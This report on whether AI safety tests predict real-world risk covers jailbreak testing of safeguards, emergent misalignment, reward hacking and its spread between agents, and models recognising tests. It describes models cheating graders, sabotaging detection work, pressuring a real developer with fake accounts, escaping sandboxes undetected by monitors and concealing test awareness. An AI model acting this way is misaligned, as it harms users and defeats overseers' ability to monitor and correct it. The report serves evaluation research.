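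Individual forecasts have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was only a little over 2 hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

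METR's November figure of 27 hours looks much closer to her first forecast, but she made both forecasts with METR's earlier tasks in mind, and the new ones are harder. There is another problem with comparing horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

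Outsiders may also lack the evidence to predict a change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Trends help decide how often to retest and how wide a margin to leave, but they are much less reliable for ruling out a specific ability in a specific model. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished.

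## What can tests of AI safeguards show when attackers adapt?

AISI ran the Zero Energy test with GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards switched off. When the public can use the model, its danger also depends on how well those safeguards work against people who try to get past them. Testers call a method that gets past a safeguard a jailbreak.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, testers write a list of harmful requests, send them to the model and count how many it refuses. The list may include known jailbreaks, but it stays the same however the model responds. In an adaptive test, the testers know something about the defence, see which attempts fail and change their approach. They stop when they succeed or run out of time.

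Fixed conditions are enough for gusts, because next year's gusts will not concentrate on a length that the engineers missed.

Suppose a safeguard blocks 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests on a list. Someone who sends requests like those on the list will nearly always fail. But an attacker who adapts will look for a request like the ten that got through, or for one that isn't on the list, and can then use it repeatedly. The 99 percent is an average over the list, so it doesn't measure the worst case that the attacker is looking for.

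Two tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, show the difference between trying known attacks and developing new ones. The model's safeguards include a detector that screens its internal activity for signs of hacking and a second AI model that examines whatever the detector flags and can block it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an outside partner sent the launch version harmful single requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. AISI's testers developed a new jailbreak for the same version within a few hours and got answers to single requests about hacking.

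The first result is still useful, because many would-be attackers only copy what they find online. But it provides very little evidence about attackers who can invent new attacks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similarly mixed results in April 2026. On fixed sets of hacking-related conversations, OpenAI gave it compliance scores of 0.928 and 0.975 out of 1. AISI's experts then took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The scores cover only the model's own training and include harmless requests that it should answer, whereas AISI attacked the safeguards as a whole. Even allowing for these differences, nobody could have predicted from the scores how long the jailbreak would take to develop.

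Some tests are harder for a safeguard to withstand than a fixed list of attacks, but easier than an expert with a new idea. In one, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a simulated attacker can change tactics during a conversation, but its strategies come from earlier exercises by OpenAI's own testers.

Fixed tests work best for checking whether old jailbreaks still fail. OpenAI reran earlier jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra to check this, and separately ran new rounds of automated attacks. Fixed tests can also compare two models. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

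### How long safeguards have withstood experts

Universal jailbreaks are the most serious kind because they work on a wide range of harmful requests, so the attacker does not have to start again for each. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how AISI's experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two models released six months apart. The earlier model took them 10 minutes, using a jailbreak that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new jailbreak.

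AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The table adds the main results that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

| Safeguards tested | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed model, biology | AISI experts | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
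| Later unnamed model, biology | AISI experts | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| GPT-5.5, hacking | AISI experts | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, hacking | AISI experts | A few hours, then about 2 more days | Answers to single requests, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them |
| Fable 5, hacking | Participants in a private competition | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
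| Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, hacking | Participants in a public competition | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that each worked on one task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, hacking | Trajectory Labs, a testing company | 5 days adapting an earlier jailbreak | Completed one of the harder tasks |

These figures are weak evidence of a trend because an hour of testing is not a standard unit. AISI warned that its time on Fable 5 did not measure how the model compared with others, because the testing period was short and the team had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. Davies (2025), who works on AISI's tests of safeguards, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*.

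The time needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on the topic. For one model, Davies' team needed about five hours to find one for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time also depends on the company, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

A more capable model is not necessarily better protected. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a general science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into their defences. A good result for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for its successor, or even for the same model on another topic.

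### What a claim about a safeguard should include

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that an outside competition had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The claim appears in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The details in the System Card support a longer but more useful version:

*By 5 June 2026, participants in a public competition had made about 100,000 attempts, over roughly 1,000 hours, to get Claude Opus 4.8 to complete hacking tasks. It had safeguards similar to those of Fable 5, but not identical. They found no universal jailbreak and two that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. They could not connect their own programs directly to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.*

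This version says who attacked, what access they had, how much they tried, by what date, and what they could not try. It also shows that most of the work was on a different model from the one Anthropic was launching.

The number of hours spent on an attack doesn't measure the participants' skill. AISI's specialists needed only a few hours to get single answers from Fable 5 itself, although this is also easier than getting the model to complete a whole task. A thousand hours by a crowd may therefore be weaker evidence than a week by a few experts. A good claim would describe the attackers' experience with both AI models and the subject of the attack, since someone may be good at one and not the other.

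The claim also has to define what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker said he had broken the safeguards shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later set out three grades. A minor jailbreak gives the attacker help that the safeguards block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one gives a specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gives access to a whole class of dangerous help. A claim of "no universal jailbreak" therefore doesn't rule out any number of minor or narrow harmful ones.

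Finally, testers need to know that the model could have done the task without its safeguards. Otherwise, a failed attack may only show that the task was too hard for the model. For this reason, Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete. Even then, a failed attack is limited as evidence in the same way as refutation in aviation security.

### Why the evidence ages

The hours reported in these tests are the time it takes to discover a jailbreak. Using one that somebody else has discovered may take minutes, as it did with the first model in AISI's comparison. If someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find and the developer does not fix it, the next attacker can use it without repeating the search.

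Attackers also get better at finding weaknesses. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks every time the defenders made progress during two years of testing. An unchanged safeguard could therefore be broken faster today than in 2025. Boeing's 2010 wing test has not lost value in this way, because nothing people have learned since makes the wing weaker.

Developers also change the safeguards. After AISI broke through GPT-5.5's defences, OpenAI updated them, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that this version blocked all the verified, high-severity hacking jailbreaks from its other outside tests. That shows the updates worked against known attacks, but not how long AISI would have needed to find a new one.

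Within three days, Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it suspended the service for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak but that someone probably would eventually.

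Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor, because less capable models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier, an AI system that sorts requests into allowed and blocked. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the service returned the next day. The 99 percent figure is again a fixed-test result, because it measures resistance to one technique that Anthropic already knew about.

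A jailbreak can also become less serious over time. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily an attacker can obtain them. In one example, a jailbreak that let a model find the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it then. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score 0 today.

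### The case for imperfect defences

The companies do not claim their safeguards are unbreakable. Anthropic says it wants any remaining jailbreaks to take so much time and effort to produce that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Aviation also relies on delaying attackers, for example with the second cockpit barrier.

Suppose an attacker needs a week to find each jailbreak. If the company takes a day to notice and fix it, he has a working jailbreak one day in eight. If the company takes a month, he has one about four days in five. The speed of the response can matter as much as the strength of the safeguard, but tests that count the hours experts need to find a jailbreak measure only the strength.

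There is good evidence that defences have made attacks harder. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could send Fable 5 up to 400 messages per attempt and start again after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 and 73 percent for Opus 4.7, each with its usual safeguards. This comparison is more reliable than comparing the hours different teams spent on attacks, because the attacker and tasks were the same for all three models, but it covers only one attacker, which Anthropic built itself.

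Some evidence also suggests that layered safeguards help. When experts tested GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, they could sometimes get past the model's training, but a separate classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added detectors that can stop an answer while the model is writing it and systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. However, AISI's six-hour jailbreak worked against GPT-5.5 even though the model's hacking safeguards had several layers.

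There is less evidence that account bans work. OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban an account that shows signs of malicious hacking, but its description of the process for GPT-5.5 gives no figures on how quickly this happens or how many attacks it stops. If testers keep their accounts throughout a test, the hours they take may understate how long a real attacker, who could be banned, would need. Anthropic now keeps data from Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

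Stronger safeguards interfere more with ordinary use. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the new classifier in June added false alarms during routine programming. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but they also disrupt legitimate work. A company that runs its own model can tighten or loosen its safeguards after release. Anthropic started with a very broad block on biology and later rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses.

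Rapid detection works best against harm that takes many steps. A criminal who wants to break into hundreds of companies needs the model's help for a long time, and every request gives the developer another chance to notice. Detection is much less useful if the attacker needs only one answer, because the attacker still has it after the developer closes the account.

### When the developer releases the weights

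These repairs also depend on the developer running the model itself. Once it has published the weights, anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse and run it without the classifiers. The developer cannot ban those users or see what they do, and a fix protects only the copies whose owners choose to install it. The FAA can order every US airline to fix an unsafe aircraft, but no developer has that power over people who hold its weights.

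Evidence about the safeguards of a model with published weights has to be much stronger from the start, because those safeguards have to withstand whatever attackers learn for as long as copies exist. For a service that the company can change the next month, it may be enough that experts tried for a week and failed to break the safeguards.

One possible safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI found that this was effective and selective in models that work with proteins, but that further training by someone else might undo it.

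Even so, safeguards on the best closed models can delay attackers. AISI reported in July 2026 that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap continues, strong safeguards on a closed model could keep a new hacking ability from most attackers for several months, while defenders use it to find and repair flaws in their software.

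## Does behaviour seen in tests predict behaviour in use?

A model can cause harm even when nobody attacks its safeguards. A company that lets a model work on its files for hours needs to know what the model will do, as well as what it can do. Testers can watch a model in a few thousand situations, but users will put it in millions of others.

### Between the test points and beyond them

Suppose engineers measure the lift on a wing at 200 and 300 knots, keeping the wing's angle and the air density the same. Estimating the lift at 250 knots is interpolation because that speed lies between the two they measured, while estimating it at 600 knots is extrapolation because that speed lies outside that range.

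In these conditions, lift grows with the square of speed. If the wing produces 4 units of lift at 200 knots, it produces 6.25 at 250 and 9 at 300. A straight line between the measurements at 200 and 300 knots would give 6.5 at 250, which is 4 percent too high, so even interpolation is more accurate with the right equation.

At 600 knots the same equation gives 36 units. But near the speed of sound, shock waves form on the wing and lift no longer follows that equation. Engineers know roughly where it stops working. Beyond that point they use other equations and check the results in flight.

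Nobody has an equation like this for a language model's behaviour. It isn't clear what "between" would mean, since a question about tax and a request to repair a program have no midpoint. One extra sentence in a prompt can change what a model does, so a tester can't easily tell whether a new situation lies inside the range already tested.

Developers therefore have to discover by experiment how a model generalises from its training. Several of these experiments have had surprising results.

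### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming.

The modified GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. For example, it recommended dangerous activities to bored users and wrote that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the modified model gave such answers about 6 percent of the time.

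Two control copies did not change in this way. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but in its training examples the user had asked for the flawed code for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the broader change. It seems to have mattered that the answers in the original examples deceived the user.

The researchers also trained a version on examples where the code was flawed only if the prompt contained a certain trigger. This version often gave hostile answers when the trigger was present but almost never without it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have passed the model.

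The effect is uneven, and most answers from the misaligned models were normal. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the unevenness. They tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that learned the narrow task as well as the others and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. That suggests the unevenness isn't random, although a developer would have to know which questions to check.

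### When a model learns to cheat

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the grader's test and prints the expected answer.

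Models also do this outside training. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to reach AISI's test systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme where those methods worked.

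Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other behaviour. When asked to work on code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs, although none of the training tasks had rewarded sabotage.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent. A developer who had tested it only in chat would have concluded that the problem was gone.

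The most useful control was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. As in Betley's experiment with the security class, the same act had much less effect on other conduct when the instructions permitted it.

The experiment shows that developers can't assume cheating on programming tasks is a problem only for programming. It doesn't show how often the problem arises in normal training, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks where those methods would work.

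### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to help its user and a model that tries only to score well will behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, a tester has to use cases where the grader rewards something else.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows its grader by changing what the model believed the grader rewarded. Two copies of a model were each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. If the first copy then favoured finishing the task over honesty more than the second did,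 the model was following the grader.

Researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in the same training run. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
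|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents. Its honesty therefore appears to have depended on what it predicted the grader would reward, and this dependence grew during training.

The researchers also checked whether the method would make any model seem to follow its grader. They trained three models, each to please one known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method identified the correct party each time. The researchers also measured harmless choices of programming style in 14 sets of tasks. As o3's training went on, it sided with the grader more often on average, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

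These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the 87 percent is weak evidence about the model that OpenAI released. The tests also covered only programming, and the strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks. But in other models too, good behaviour in training may have more than one cause. A model that is honest because the grader checks for honesty may stop being honest where no grader is checking.

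### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testers usually examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, involving 20,111 agents in total, on whether one agent's cheating affects others. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

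Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

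Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and included two other OpenAI models.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44 percent is much higher than the 7 percent for agents working alone, probably because of a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave single agents this sentence and no record of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated. In a team with an empty record and without the sentence, only 4 of 68 did. A small difference in instructions could therefore change a test's result greatly.

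Catching the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. With the warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one marked as accepted.

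The spread also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Among the gpt-5.6-luna agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 versus 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30 percent of agents on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

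Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, so the 94 percent figure does not predict how agents in a real company would behave. But the model had the same weights alone and in a team, so testing the agent alone would have missed most of the cheating.

### When the model suspects a test

A machine that can recognise a test may pass it without being safe. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's engineers had programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training includes a lot of writing about AI and, often, many artificial tasks.

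AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described findings from the institute's tests of models before release. One test examined alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of the runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

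A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act normally. The important question is how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour with serious consequences as low. But the new model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

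Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. The objection is fair, because readers can't adjust the 3.1 percent without that information.

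A small outside experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards.

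If a safety test were as obvious to the model as that added line, testers would see one-fifth of the cheating that happens without the line. But the experiment used one task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be wrong. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

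Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be judged, or worse because it assumes nobody will get hurt. Testers therefore can't correct their results by adding a fixed percentage. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that everything was simulated.

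Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being more aware that they were being evaluated.

### How testers try to correct for suspicion

The simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and set aside the runs in which it mentions being tested. This works badly if the model seldom writes down its suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, describes AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions.

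Excluding runs in which the model considers whether it is in a test may also leave too few. Suppose the model considers this in 960 of 1,000 runs and behaves well in the other 40. The tester can then be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in less than about 7 percent of runs like those 40. The 40 may also be unusual, perhaps because they contained nothing tempting enough to make the model suspicious.

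Testers can try to make a test more realistic with believable files, names and tool responses, but small inconsistencies may still reveal that it is a test. As models get better at detecting these inconsistencies, testers have to do more work to make a test equally convincing.

Another approach, called steering, is to change the model's internal activity. Researchers look for a pattern that appears when the model suspects a test, then weaken or strengthen it and see how the behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, because the researchers changed the suspicion themselves.

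Steering has weaknesses too. A model may represent the same suspicion in several ways, and the researchers may suppress only one. They may also disturb something else, such as the model's general caution, so a good experiment would include a control in which they change an unrelated pattern by the same amount. Outside testers often can't steer a model because they can only send it prompts. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to the model's internals.

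Training a model on invented documents can avoid part of the problem. Højmark and colleagues used such documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They had seen this with GPT-5.5, which treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. But the training may have side effects. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty.

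Developers can also watch what models do in use. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring is less artificial than a test, but a model may also change its behaviour when it knows it is being monitored. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

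Monitors are also missing more misconduct. AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so monitoring still works best against misconduct that is hard to hide.

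None of these methods gives testers a reliable number for converting a test result into a forecast of behaviour in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What carries over from tests to use

Much of the behaviour seen in tests carries over to use. Models follow instructions, write working programs and refuse harmful requests in situations that their training did not include.

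Some misconduct also appears in both tests and use, which makes it possible to study. The simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced the pattern of the real incident, including the mistaken reasoning about simulated people. AISI and Anthropic also both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested. But Järviniemi and colleagues already knew what they were trying to reproduce, and thinking of the right simulation before an incident is harder.

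Training can also be regular enough to forecast in some respects. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen et al. tested 13 models and 10 training methods and found that the main changes inside models during reinforcement learning followed nearly straight lines. They could extrapolate the rest of the training from an early part, which sped it up by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96 percent of reasoning performance. This is good evidence that progress on the trained skill is predictable, but it doesn't show whether a model will keep a promise or copy a teammate's cheating.

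Even two tests of the same model's conduct can disagree. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but it cheated about 30 percent of the time in the wider benchmark that peralice helped build. Another group, whose work Vaid discusses, found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A developer that relied on just one of these tests could easily misjudge which model was safer.

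Experience with earlier models is also evidence about new ones. Anthropic's August risk report uses it as part of the argument that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. Aviation engineers similarly compare a new aircraft with an approved design, but they can say which features the two share and calculate the effects of the differences. Anthropic's report warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers make models larger.

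### A first theory of how traits spread

To extrapolate with confidence, developers would need a theory of which traits a given kind of training will strengthen. One starting point is an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

When the equation is applied to training, z is how strongly an answer shows some trait, and w is the factor by which a training step changes how often the model gives that answer. The bars and the E stand for averages. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have a higher w. The second term covers changes in the trait within each answer, and is zero if the model chooses from a fixed list of answers.

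Suppose half of a model's answers contain an apology, and those answers happen to be more accurate than the others. Training therefore multiplies their frequency by 1.2 and that of the other answers by 0.8. The covariance between containing an apology and this multiplier, w, is 0.1, and the average of w is 1, so the share of answers with an apology rises from 50 to 60 percent. Apologies become more common because the answers containing them are more accurate, even though the grader doesn't reward apologies themselves.

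*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea. Its first experiment uses a very simple system that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. As the equation predicts, traits that were positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, although the reward did not depend directly on either. The study then applies the equation to reinforcement learning in small language models.

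The equation explains what happens on the training tasks once somebody has measured the covariance there. It doesn't predict whether the model will also apologise when it negotiates a contract or controls a robot.

The result of training also depends on how the model behaves at the start. Training can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries, so a habit that is common at the start is rewarded more often and may displace an equally good but rarer one. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this "rich-get-richer" effect. If the effect is strong in large models, two developers could use the same tasks and graders and still produce models that behave differently.

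The variety of the training may matter too. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high score and aims for that. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts and divides them evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards may work in all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds there are.

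In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where reward-seeking dominates and cases where it doesn't is close to a straight line, which gives a rule for how much variety it takes.

Developers often add variety to training so that good behaviour carries over to new situations. If the hypothesis is right, this variety could also strengthen a motive that produces good behaviour only when the model expects to be graded.

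The o3 results fit the hypothesis, since the model followed the grader more as its training continued. But they come from one training run, so they show the effect of more training, not of more variety. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training copies of one large model with the same amount of computing, some on ten kinds of task and others on a thousand. They could then use the method of Højmark and colleagues to measure which copies were more likely to side with the grader, including on kinds of task that neither group had seen.

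## Can AI risk be given a number like aviation's one in a billion?

The best-known number in aviation safety is the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, about one in a billion per flight hour. British officials derived this limit by dividing a rough accident rate into shares, rather than from engineering measurements.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The officials were writing safety standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. The FAA recounts their reasoning in an appendix to its guidance on system safety. They started from a rate of about one severe accident in every million flight hours, and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Analysing every hazard and adding up the results was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions,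 and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same numbers. It keeps them because aircraft designed to meet them, and to be fail-safe, have been acceptably safe in service. It does not treat them as targets for the accident rate.

The FAA also applies the number only to "statistically controllable" causes of hazards, such as a pump with a known failure rate. If experience shows that a failure condition can happen, a calculation that gives 10⁻⁹ is not enough for approval. For some equipment, including escape slides and emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of this calculation, because evacuations differ too much for anyone to work out the probabilities.

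Conversations with an AI model vary at least as much as evacuations. To repeat the British derivation for AI, a regulator would need to start from a rate of severe accidents, but there is no long record to take one from. The regulator would also need a list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and that list would go out of date whenever a model gained a new ability.
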